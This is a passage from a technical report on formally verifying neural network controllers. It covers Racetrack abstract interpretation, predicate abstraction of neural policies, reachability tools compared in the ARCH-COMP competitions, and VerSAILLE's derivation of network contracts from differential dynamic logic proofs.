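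Two kinds of noise made the task harder. With environment noise, the program may ignore the network at any step and leave the velocity unchanged, so the analysis has to cover both possibilities. The program switches this noise off within a set distance of an obstacle, because otherwise some crashes would be unavoidable. The distance was set to 3, 2 or 1 cells, and fewer starting positions were proved safe at shorter distances. With network noise, the vehicle may take any acceleration in which the network's confidence could be above 0.25, not just the one with the highest confidence. The confidences add up to 1, so at most three accelerations can be above 0.25 at once, though an imprecise network analysis may include more.

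The analysis ran separately for each starting cell. It either proved that the vehicle always reaches a goal, proved only that it never crashes, or failed to rule out a crash. The table shows how many starting cells got the first result with well-trained networks. In these runs, the environment noise stops 3 cells away from an obstacle. The numbers of free cells are approximate counts from the published maps.

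| Map | Free cells | Noise | Goal proved, DeepSymbol | Goal proved, Eran | Minutes per start, DeepSymbol | Minutes per start, Eran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35) | 235 | Environment | 216 | 214 | 15 | 8 |
| Big (30 × 33) | 550 | Environment | 455 | 459 | 19 | 17 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | 685 | Environment | 499 | 485 | 12 | 18 |
| Small | 235 | Network | 170 | 181 | 16 | 8 |
| Big | 550 | Network | 109 | 131 | 13 | 14 |
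| Ring | 685 | Network | 195 | 203 | 8 | 13 |

When havoc replaced the network analysis, Crab did not prove arrival or the absence of crashes for any starting cell, so all of the gain comes from the exchange. With environment noise, the coupled analysis proved arrival for roughly 70% to 90% of the free cells.

With network noise, the share on the big map drops from over 80% to between 20% and 24%. It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from approximation, since a vehicle that sometimes takes its second or third choice may really crash from many of those cells.

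DeepSymbol proved the second possible result, that the vehicle never crashes, for only 7 cells over the three maps with environment noise. Eran proved it for 82, of which 71 were on the ring. These proofs cover only 50 steps, so a vehicle that has neither crashed nor arrived by then might still crash later. Proofs of arrival don't have this weakness, since the run ends once the vehicle reaches a goal.

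The quality of the network also affects what can be proved. Christakis and colleagues compared networks that collected over 70%, about 50% and about 30% of the maximum reward, and as expected they proved arrival from fewer cells for the worse networks. But on the big map, they proved the absence of crashes more often for the 30% network than for the 50% one. They suspect that a network learns mainly to avoid crashing early in training, because training penalises a crash more than getting stuck.

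They also added a lookahead, in which the program simulates up to three further steps with the network's choices and reverses the acceleration if the simulation predicts a crash. This makes the vehicle safer but the program harder to analyse. On the small map with a middling network, the analysis could prove some starting cells only with the lookahead. It proved a few cells with one step of lookahead but not with three, because the extra complexity made the analysis less precise. The average time per starting cell rose from 28 minutes without lookahead to 72 minutes with one step and 107 with three.

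Over the same three settings, the network analysis's share of the running time fell from 45% to 15% and then 11%, even though the program called the network more often. In the table's runs without lookahead, DeepSymbol took between 16% and 37% of the time and Eran between 38% and 65%. A faster network analysis could therefore cut the running time considerably in many of the runs without lookahead, but by at most 15% in those with it.

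### How much Racetrack proves

Christakis and colleagues describe their 2021 work as a first step, and the experiment is limited. Each proof covers one starting cell, so the results for the ring took nearly 700 runs, spread over a 48-core machine. The program uses only whole numbers because Crab, like most program analysers, has difficulty with floating-point arithmetic. The network has at most a few hundred neurons, and its inputs are already meaningful quantities like distances. A network that drives from camera images would be much harder to verify.

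It is also unclear whether Racetrack needs abstract interpretation. Christakis and colleagues justify it by the number of possible runs. With two possibilities at each of 50 steps, there can be 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵, which is far too many to try one by one. But many of these runs pass through the same states. Jörg Hoffmann, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with other colleagues on verifying networks that choose actions. They left Racetrack out of their experiments because listing its states solves it easily.

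A rough count suggests that the Racetrack problem can be checked by listing every state. The vehicle can be in about 685 places on the ring, and its velocity in each direction has to be less than 50 cells per step or it would leave the map. That makes fewer than 7 million combinations of position and velocity, and a computer can run a small network on all of them and follow the moves from there. Listing states stops working once there are many more variables or the values are real numbers, as in the car's case, so exchanging results can still be useful for those problems. The Racetrack results show how much the exchange gains over havoc, but they don't show much about how it would compare with other methods on a problem where those methods struggle.

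### Splitting the states with predicates

In the acceleration example, dividing the speeds into pieces made a proof possible, but somebody had to choose the pieces. Predicate abstraction, an older technique for ordinary programs, chooses them by trial and error. A predicate is a condition on the program's variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. States that agree on every predicate form one group, and the analysis follows the moves between groups. If it finds a route to an unsafe group, but no real run could take that route, it adds predicates to exclude the route and tries again. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) extended the technique to neural action policies, networks that choose from a fixed list of actions.

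For each action and each pair of groups, their method checks whether the first group contains a state where the network chooses the action and the action leads into the second group. Each query covers the network's inputs, its choice and the effect on the program's state, so within a query the method keeps the link between input and output that the interval exchange loses at every call. Solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic answer the queries, with help from Marabou, a network verifier. Each query needs only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking, the main alternative, checks a whole run at once and needs a copy for every step.

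In the 2022 version, a person still had to supply the predicates. With too few, each group covers a large region of inputs and the queries about the network are slow, but adding predicates can increase the number of groups exponentially, up to 2ⁿ for n predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) considered the need to supply predicates by hand the method's most important limitation. It also noted that the method needs access to the network's weights and a formal model of the decision problem.

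The same year, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. In a toy example of how this works, a vehicle starts at speed 0 and can either hold its speed or accelerate by 2. The network accelerates at speeds below 4 and holds at 4 or above, so the real speeds are 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and so on. Speeds of 5 or more are unsafe.

1. The method first separates speeds below 5 from the unsafe ones. It finds a route to danger, because the network accelerates at speed 3, which is in the safe group, and 3 + 2 = 5. But the vehicle starts at 0 and is only at 2 after one acceleration, so the route is spurious. Accelerating leads to 5 or more only from speeds of at least 3, so the method adds the predicate "speed ≥ 3".
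2. The next route has two accelerations. From 0 they lead to 4, which is still safe, so this route is spurious too. Working backwards again gives "speed ≥ 1".
3. The groups are now {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and the unsafe speeds. The next route has three accelerations, and these really would take the vehicle from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. However, at speed 4 the network doesn't accelerate. The analysis was misled because speed 3 is in the same group, and there it does.
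4. The method adds "speed > 3" to separate the two, along with what that condition requires one and two steps earlier. Now it finds no route to an unsafe speed, and the proof is complete.

The first two corrections would occur in any program. The third is specific to neural networks, because the move was possible and only the network's output ruled it out. Ideally, the new predicate would describe the boundary between the states where the network accelerates and those where it holds. Vinzent and colleagues leave that for future work and separate only the two states that were confused.

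In this toy example every safe speed ends up in its own group, so the method does no better than listing the states. On a larger problem it can stop while most groups still contain many states. The variables are whole numbers with fixed limits, so there are finitely many states to separate. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the method always ends with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe run, though it might take an impractically long time.

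They tested it on planning problems with known rules: stacking blocks, sliding the tiles of an 8-puzzle, and driving a delivery truck over a bridge with a weight limit. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours per problem, the best version proved 14 of 27 networks safe and found unsafe runs for 6, leaving 7 undecided. The quickest safety proof took under 9 seconds, and the slowest took over 11 hours 44 minutes. In one four-block problem, going from 16 to 64 neurons per layer increased the time from 6 minutes to 7 hours.

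Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the same problems for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. None of its algorithms proved any network safe, although on three of the six unsafe problems at least one of them found the unsafe run faster than the new method did. A simple search strategy, which first explores the groups that look most like the unsafe states, was important to the new method's success. Without this strategy, the method solved 7 fewer problems. The method usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates.

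### What has followed

Later work has widened the kinds of policy and property that predicate abstraction can handle. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) returns to choosing predicates that suit the particular network. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) covers programs that, like many real ones, take the network's top-ranked action among those possible in the current state. In the report's terms, u then depends on the program's state as well as the network's output, which complicates every query. The paper's improvements make the analysis several orders of magnitude faster than a simple implementation, and nearly as fast as the analysis that ignores whether actions are possible.

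*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces the neural network with a collection of decision trees, and the conversion problem recurs. Veritas, the tool that analyses the trees, accepts only questions about boxes, whereas the predicates can be any linear conditions, such as x ≤ y. The method encodes these conditions as extra trees and adds them to the policy, so Veritas can handle them exactly, without the loss of precision that would come from rounding each one up to a box.

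The earlier versions count a policy as unsafe if it can fail at all, however unlikely the failure. The most recent extension, presented in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a given limit. Repeating this check with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on that probability. The paper reports useful bounds on problems where existing probabilistic model checkers proved ineffective.

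Neither Racetrack nor these extensions show whether the exchange still works when the program has tens of thousands of lines. The extensions all start from a planning model with a list of variables and rules, which somebody has to write and which may differ from the code that runs. Neuro-aware analysis works on the C program itself, but its published results only cover programs of up to 400 lines. Checking many steps at once is still less developed than checking one step. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check whether a network can choose an unsafe action in a given state, but not what happens afterwards.

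## Following the feedback loop through the physical world

On Racetrack, the vehicle jumps from cell to cell and the program computes each jump. A real vehicle keeps moving between calls to the network. Differential equations describe this motion by giving the rate at which each quantity changes. In adaptive cruise control, a common test problem, velocity is the rate at which a car's position changes, acceleration is the rate at which its velocity changes, and the acceleration moves towards the value that the network last commanded. Engineers call the physical part of such a system the plant. In this report's terms, the plant is part of s.

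The computer measures the plant's state at fixed intervals, runs the network and holds the resulting command constant until the next measurement. This is called sample-and-hold, and the interval is the control period, 0.1 seconds for the cruise controller. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also models the code on either side of the network. In its example of one spacecraft docking with another, the embedding e rescales the position and velocity and computes the current speed and speed limit. The unembedding u applies tanh to keep each thrust command between −1 and 1.

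### One control period at a time

The safety question is whether any starting state in a given set can lead to an unsafe state. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, point out that no algorithm can answer such questions for every system of this kind. Tools therefore compute a set that contains every state the system can reach, and perhaps some it can't. This is reachability analysis, and it works as follows:

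1. Start with a set of possible states.
2. Pass the set through e, bound the network's output, and pass that bound through u to get the possible commands.
3. Push the set through the differential equations for one control period, allowing every possible command.
4. Use the set at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat.

The third step must cover every moment of the period, because a car can hit something between two measurements. The sets that cover these periods are called flowpipes. If no flowpipe contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered. To prove that a system reaches a goal, the tool checks that the whole set lies inside the goal at some moment.

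### How a stable system seems to explode

Suppose that x changes at a constant rate c during each one-second period, and that the network returns c = −0.5x. The next value is x + c = 0.5x, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the two analyses exchange intervals, the results are very different:

| Steps | True range of x | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
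| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

The error comes from the addition, which pairs x = 1 with c = 0.5 even though the network returns 0.5 only when x = −1. A better network verifier wouldn't help, because −0.5 to 0.5 is the network's true output range for x between −1 and 1. This is the dependency problem, which also ruined the bound in the acceleration example. In a closed loop, each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. Wang and colleagues report that early attempts to combine interval analysis of the network with an existing plant analysis failed mainly because they ignored this interaction.

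### What to send across the boundary

One remedy is to describe both x and c with the same symbols. A zonotope is a set of values written as a centre plus multiples of symbols that each range from −1 to 1. If x = ε₁, the network analysis can return c = −0.5ε₁, and the sum is 0.5ε₁. After ten steps, the analysis gives the exact result, 0.5¹⁰ε₁, or about 0.001ε₁. The two analyses must share the symbol. If the network analysis returned −0.5ε₂, it would describe the same interval for c but lose the link to x, and the sum would again range from −1.5 to 1.5.

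Most networks are not linear, so a linear expression needs an error term. Suppose c is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. The network analysis then returns −0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, with a new symbol for the error. The next state is 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, and the one after that is 0.25ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ + 0.1ε₃. Old errors shrink along with the state, so the bound settles near ±0.2. With intervals, it would reach ±69 after ten steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses shared symbols in this way for every part of the loop and extends the method from linear expressions to polynomials.

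A Taylor model also uses a polynomial, usually in the variables of the initial state, together with an interval for the error. The network f(x) = −max(0, x), again with x between −1 and 1, illustrates how the extra terms help. It moves positive values to 0 and leaves negative ones unchanged, so the true range of the next x is −1 to 0.

| What the network analysis returns | Expression for c | Bound on the next x |
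|---|---|---|
| Interval | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| Linear expression with error | −x/2 − 1/4 ± 1/4 | [−1, 0.5] |
| Quadratic Taylor model | −x²/4 − x/2 − 1/8 ± 1/8 | [−1, 0.25] |
| Linear expressions, inputs split at zero | 0 for x ≤ 0, −x for x ≥ 0 | [−1, 0] |

The last row splits the initial set, much as the acceleration example split the speeds. Splitting works less well with intervals. For x between 0 and 1, the interval for c is still [−1, 0], so the next x could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Narrower pieces improve the bound, but cutting each of six variables into ten pieces requires a million separate analyses.

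### One step of POLAR

POLAR, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, uses Taylor models for both the network and the plant. For the network f(x) = −max(0, x), one control period goes like this:

1. The starting state is x = x₀, where x₀ is between −1 and 1, with no error.
2. POLAR works through the network layer by layer, multiplying Taylor models by the weights and adding the constants. Here the ReLU's input is just x₀.
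3. It replaces the ReLU with a polynomial and an error interval. The quadratic (x₀ + 1)²/4 is never below the ReLU and is furthest above it at zero, where the gap is 1/4. Lowering the quadratic by 1/8 and allowing an error of ±1/8 therefore covers the ReLU everywhere.
4. The output layer multiplies by −1, which gives the quadratic model in the table.
5. POLAR solves the differential equation with this command held constant. After t seconds the state is x₀ + ct, and the flowpipe covers every t from 0 to 1. Most plants have no exact formula for the solution, so the tool computes a polynomial in x₀ and t and an error interval that covers the difference.
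6. At t = 1 the state is x₀/2 − x₀²/4 − 1/8 ± 1/8. This becomes the starting set for the next period.

The new starting set is still a formula in x₀, so the analysis keeps the link between the current and initial states over many periods. The error interval doesn't have this link and can grow like the intervals in the first example. Verisig 2.0, an earlier tool, also passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. When Huang and colleagues ran it on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, analyzing the first three control periods took over five hours, and in the fourth the error interval for the network's output reached 10¹⁵.

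Part of this growth comes from repeatedly enclosing sets in boxes, which is known as the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but if its box replaces it after each turn, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square. A network's layers cause the same effect because each one multiplies its inputs by a matrix. POLAR combines the matrices first and computes a box only once, at the end. This makes its running time grow with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

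POLAR also has two ways to approximate a smooth activation function, and it tries both because the closer fit can give the worse result. In one example with a sigmoid neuron, a polynomial with an error below 0.0002 led to an error of about 0.047 after POLAR combined it with the model of the neuron's input. Another polynomial had a slightly larger error of 0.00024 but led to a combined error of 0.025.

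With both improvements, POLAR analysed the quadrotor for 50 control periods in 21 minutes, starting from a set in which six of the variables could each be off by 0.4. Without either one, it could not finish from that set. From an initial set with an uncertainty of 0.05, it took less than five minutes. The running time rose much more steeply with the size of the initial set than with the size of the network.

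### Other tools

Wang and colleagues divide the tools into two groups. Some compute only the range of possible states. Others, including POLAR and Verisig 2.0, approximate the function from initial states to later ones.

| Tool | Network analysis | Plant analysis | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Star sets (sets that linear constraints describe) | Zonotopes, from CORA | Range |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Range |
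| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Range |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models, smooth activations only | Taylor models | Function |
| POLAR | Taylor models | Taylor models | Function |

Tools in the range group are easier to build because they can reuse existing analyses of the network and the plant, and they are sound if both analyses are. But they can lose precision where the two analyses meet. JuliaReach, for example, has to convert between Taylor models and zonotopes at every control period. In tests by Huang and colleagues, NNV ran out of memory on the quadrotor's first step.

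However, the grouping doesn't reliably predict performance. CORA now outperforms every other tool on the quadrotor in the field's yearly competition. Its polynomial zonotopes use shared symbols and polynomial terms, but those symbols don't stand for the initial state.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools running on the same 64-core server with 12 benchmarks. The organisers call it a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the network's output and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. The table shows the seconds that it, CORA and JuliaReach took to prove some of the properties:

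| Benchmark | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle reaches its goal | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Rotating body avoids a set of states | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
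| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas network verifiers can prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. The loop is harder to analyse than the network alone because the tool must repeat the analysis at every control period, starting from a set that already contains errors. The tools have improved. In tests by Huang and colleagues, neither Verisig 2.0 nor NNV could solve the rotating-body problem, and POLAR took over three minutes on a laptop-class machine. Three tools now solve essentially the same problem in under eight seconds, although on a much faster computer.

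Several successes depended on splitting or shrinking the initial set. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces, which helps explain why it took nearly an hour. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's property only after shrinking each of the six uncertain ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. Only CORA produced a proof for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and that proof covers 40% of each initial range, or less than 3% of the volume. CartPole has a control period of 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds requires 500 passes through the loop.

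The two robot controllers show that training matters as well. They have the same architecture, but one was trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first, and 2.3 seconds for the second. If the network can be retrained, changing the training may therefore help more than improving the analysis.

The spacecraft problem remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues blame the non-linear speed limit, which falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The initial set probably adds to the difficulty. At the corner of the set nearest the target, the limit is about 0.403, and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so the proof has to begin with a margin of less than 2%. JuliaReach found a proof when the initial velocities were halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

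Tools can also refute a property. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that a simple airplane model and one of the two double-pendulum controllers violate their requirements. Because a simulation only approximates the differential equations, CORA runs a reachability analysis along the simulated path to confirm that a violation is real.

Some results carry the same benchmark name but concern different systems. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, without sample-and-hold. It proved the cruise controller safe in 0.12 seconds, but it found that a pendulum controller fails where the other three tools had proved that it succeeds. Both answers can be right, since a controller may work with one kind of feedback and not the other. (For the rotating body, the competition report lists immrax's result as a refutation in one place and describes a proof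 in another.)

In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The tools instead fixed one rule for the pilot, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even the second rule may not be the worst case, because a different response could change the later advisories and lead to a closer encounter. Proofs for these two rules therefore don't establish safety for every response.

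Progress since 2025 has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same four tools plus NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The four returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before. JuliaReach cut its time for the other double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote their Taylor-model code.

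### From seconds to for ever

These proofs cover between 1 and 20 seconds of operation, or 40 for the spacecraft with the smaller range of initial velocities. That can be enough for a task with a natural end, such as a single encounter between two aircraft. But Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip is. Over a long trip, the accumulated error usually makes the computed sets useless. Daggitt and colleagues add that performance falls quickly as the system becomes more complex or the period longer.

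A bounded analysis can still give an unbounded guarantee if the reachable set returns inside an earlier one. Let Rₖ be the set computed for the start of period k, and suppose R₁₂ lies inside R₁₀. The analysis has already shown that every state in R₁₀ leads to a state in R₁₂ two periods later. Since every state in R₁₂ is also in R₁₀, it too leads to a state in R₁₂ two periods later. By induction this continues forever, so the flowpipes already computed cover every later moment. If they contain no unsafe state, the system is always safe. This is the same kind of fixpoint as the interval [0, 3] in the example of a network that sets a vehicle's speed.

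For the network f(x) = −max(0, x), analyzing a single one-second step with the Taylor model is enough to bound x for all time. The analysis shows that x goes from [−1, 1] into [−1, 0.25], which lies inside the starting set, so the same bound holds after every later step. Between measurements x moves in a straight line, so it never leaves [−1, 1]. The less precise interval analysis gives [−2, 1], which isn't inside the starting set, so it proves nothing about later steps.

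The argument has three conditions:

- The sets must describe everything that affects the future, including stored values such as a previous reading or advisory.
- The rules and the ranges of any disturbances must stay the same over time.
- The whole set must return, so a state that is merely close to the earlier set is not enough.

The last condition often fails because of the choice of variables. In the cruise-control benchmark, the positions of both cars keep increasing, so the set never returns, however well the controller keeps its distance. Replacing the two positions with the distance between the cars removes this obstacle. The cross-wind car has the same problem if the set tracks wind and velocity separately, but the set might return if it instead tracks the car's position and the sum of position, velocity and wind.

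Even with suitable variables, the controller has to pull states inwards faster than the analysis adds errors. A controller that barely keeps the system within its limits may be safe for ever even if the computed set never returns. Wang and colleagues note that computing an invariant remains difficult for plants with many variables and general non-linear equations, which is why most tools stop at a fixed time. Teuber and colleagues instead start from a logical proof that a class of controllers is safe for unlimited time.

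## Deriving the network's contract from a proof about the system

A person had to invent the contract for the cross-wind car. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, instead derives the network's contract from a proof about the rest of the system. That proof covers every controller that follows a certain rule, so the contract only has to require that the network follow it.

### A rule that leaves the controller a choice

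Teuber and colleagues explain the method with adaptive cruise control. One car follows another, which drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative while the rear car is closing in) and a the rate at which v changes. At least every T seconds, the controller chooses a value of a between −A, which is full acceleration, and B, which is full braking. The cars must never touch, so p must stay above 0. (The paper uses both signs for a in different places. Here a positive a means that the rear car is braking.)

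A control envelope is a rule that lists the actions a controller may take in each state, without picking one of them. The cruise controller's envelope has three options:

1. Brake fully, so a = B. The controller may always do this.
2. Keep the current speed, so a = 0, if 2B(p + Tv) > v².
3. Choose any a from −A to B if 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)² and at least one of these holds: −v > Ta, v > 0 or v² < 2ap.

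These conditions come from the braking distance. A car closing in at speed |v| needs a gap of v²/(2B) to match the speed of the car in front, so the invariant, 2Bp > v², means that it can still avoid a collision by braking. Options 2 and 3 also require the invariant to hold at the end of the period, when the gap will be p + Tv + ½T²a and the velocity v + Ta. The last part of option 3 covers the case where the gap would shrink to zero mid-period and then widen again.

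To see that the envelope is safe, let m = 2Bp − v². Its rate of change is 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a). Under full braking this is zero, so m stays constant and the invariant survives. If the car is closing in and brakes less than fully, m falls, but the conditions in options 2 and 3 keep it positive until the next decision. Whenever m is positive, so is p. The cars therefore never touch, however long the trip. (The paper prints the invariant with ≥. At exact equality, full braking would shrink the gap to zero just as the speeds match, so the inequality has to be strict.)

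### The same argument in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for such proofs. Its programs mix computation with physical motion, and they consist of a few kinds of step:

| Step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := B | Set a to B |
| a := * | Set a to any value at all (havoc) |
| ?Q | Continue if Q holds, otherwise discard this run |
| p′ = v, v′ = a & Q | Follow the differential equations for any length of time while Q holds |
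| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times |

The formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that at least one run of α ends with ψ true. With C₀ and C₁ for the conditions in options 2 and 3, the cruise control system is:

```
ctrl  =  a := B  ∪  (a := 0; ?C₀)  ∪  (a := *; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ B and C₁))
plant =  t := 0; (p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)
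```

Its safety is the formula

2Bp > v² → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0.

The star allows any number of rounds, so the formula has no time limit. The formula also covers the time between decisions, since the plant may stop at any moment up to T. People prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equations. The argument with m, for example, uses only rates of change, so it avoids the growing errors of reachability analysis.

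### From the envelope to a contract

An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about old and new values. With a⁺ for the new acceleration, the formula is:

a⁺ = B, or (a⁺ = 0 and C₀), or (−A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B and C₁ holds for a⁺).

ModelPlex guarantees that if the formula is true for some old and new values, the envelope has a run that makes exactly that change. Engineers can evaluate the formula while a system is running to catch bad commands. VerSAILLE uses it earlier, as part of the network contract:

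for all p and v: if 2Bp > v², the formula is true for a⁺ = f(p, v).

(The network reads p and v directly and returns an acceleration, so e and u leave the numbers unchanged.)

For example, let B = 100 and T = 0.1, and suppose the gap is 5 and closing at 25. The invariant holds, because 1,000 > 625. If the car kept its speed, the gap after one period would be 2.5, but braking would need a gap of 3.125, so the formula is false for a⁺ = 0. The formula is true if the network brakes at more than about 21.6.

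A proof of this contract says nothing about physics. To connect it with the envelope's proof, VerSAILLE represents the network as a small dL program, which Teuber and colleagues call its nondeterministic mirror:

```
mirror  =  a⁺ := *;  ?(a⁺ = f(p, v));  a := a⁺
```

The mirror sets a⁺ to any value, discards the run unless that value is the network's output, and assigns it to a. With the mirror in place of ctrl, the earlier safety formula defines precisely what it means for the system to be safe when the network controls it. Nobody has to run the mirror or type the network's weights into KeYmaera X. The paper shows that a mirror exists for networks with any of the usual activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

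The claim then follows by induction:

1. The system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of some round. By the network contract, the network's choice satisfies the ModelPlex formula.
3. The envelope could therefore have made the same choice, so anything that can happen in this round with the network can also happen with the envelope.
4. The envelope's proof covers everything that can happen with the envelope. So the cars don't touch during the round, and the invariant holds at the end of it.

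In logical terms, the mirror must refine the envelope, but only in states where the invariant holds, because the system never leaves those states.

A network is reliable only on the range of values it has trained on, so VerSAILLE lets engineers limit the model to certain ranges. They add a test to the plant that discards any run that leaves those ranges. For the cruise controller, the gap must be between 0 and 100 and the velocity between −200 and 200. The proof covers trips of any length, but it no longer applies if the rear car falls more than 100 behind. The link between the two proofs also depends on human care because, as Daggitt and colleagues point out, people combine them with pen and paper.

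### Checking polynomials with tools for linear conditions

The cross-wind contract is linear because it only adds and subtracts multiples of the readings and the correction. The cruise control contract contains v², (v + Ta⁺)² and the product a⁺p, and it combines its conditions with nested "and"s and "or"s. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions combined in a fixed arrangement.

General arithmetic solvers accept polynomials, but they need the whole network written out as equations. Teuber and colleagues tried six of them on a cruise control network with 256 neurons. One ran out of memory, three reached the 12-hour limit, and two returned "unknown" after 9 to 43 minutes.

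Their own algorithm, Mosaic, combines a linear network verifier with small exact checks. A toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how:

f(x) = x/2 + max(0, x − ½), with the contract f(x) ≥ x².

The contract is true, because the network's graph joins three points on the curve y = x² with straight lines, and the curve sags below them. Mosaic could prove it like this:

1. A violation would be an x with f(x) < x². Between 0 and 1, x² is at most x, so every violation also satisfies f(x) < x, which is linear.
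2. The network verifier looks for an x with f(x) < x and finds x = ½, where f(x) = ¼. This is a false alarm, since x² is also ¼.
3. Mosaic finds the region around that point where the network is a single linear function. For x up to ½, the ReLU outputs 0 and f(x) = x/2.
4. An exact solver checks whether x/2 < x² for any x in that region. There is none, so Mosaic discards the whole region.
5. In the remaining region, f(x) = 3x/2 − ½. The exact solver finds no violation there either, and the proof is complete.

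If the verifier had found nothing in step 2, the contract would have followed immediately, because the linear condition includes every violation. The exact check is manageable because the network has been reduced to one linear formula. This formula has one unknown per network input, so two for the cruise controller, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

Mosaic is also complete. Each region corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so there are finitely many regions, and algorithms exist that decide any question about polynomials over the real numbers. Mosaic therefore always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample, though it may take exponential time. VerSAILLE's theorem also covers networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, but Mosaic can only check piecewise linear networks.

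To handle conditions that mix "and" and "or", Mosaic divides the input space into regions that don't overlap and collects all the output conditions for each region in one query to the verifier. Multiplying the conditions out and sending each combination as a separate query would make the verifier analyse the same inputs repeatedly, because many combinations differ only in their conditions on the output. For one collision-avoidance network, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries instead of up to 39 trillion. For the cruise controller, it reduced about 2,400 combinations to 20 queries.

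### What the case studies found

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V and ran it on a laptop processor. The table shows its main results:

| Network | Hidden layers × neurons | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, as first trained | 4 × 64 | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| Cruise control, retrained | 4 × 64 | Safe outside one small region | 124 s |
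| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 6 × 45 | Safe | 21 min |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 6 × 45 | Safe | 17 min |
| Collision avoidance after six other advisories | 6 × 45 each | Unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples | 3.7–5.5 h each |

The first cruise control network gave an unsafe output at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and in a simulation from a nearby state the cars crashed. Mosaic lists every unsafe region, so Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with about 13% of the training runs starting inside those regions. After two rounds, the only unsafe region left had gaps below 0.08. They suggest an emergency brake for that region, which would complete the proof because full braking satisfies the formula in every state. The system is still a toy example because its braking limit of 100, in metres and seconds, is about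 ten times the acceleration of gravity.

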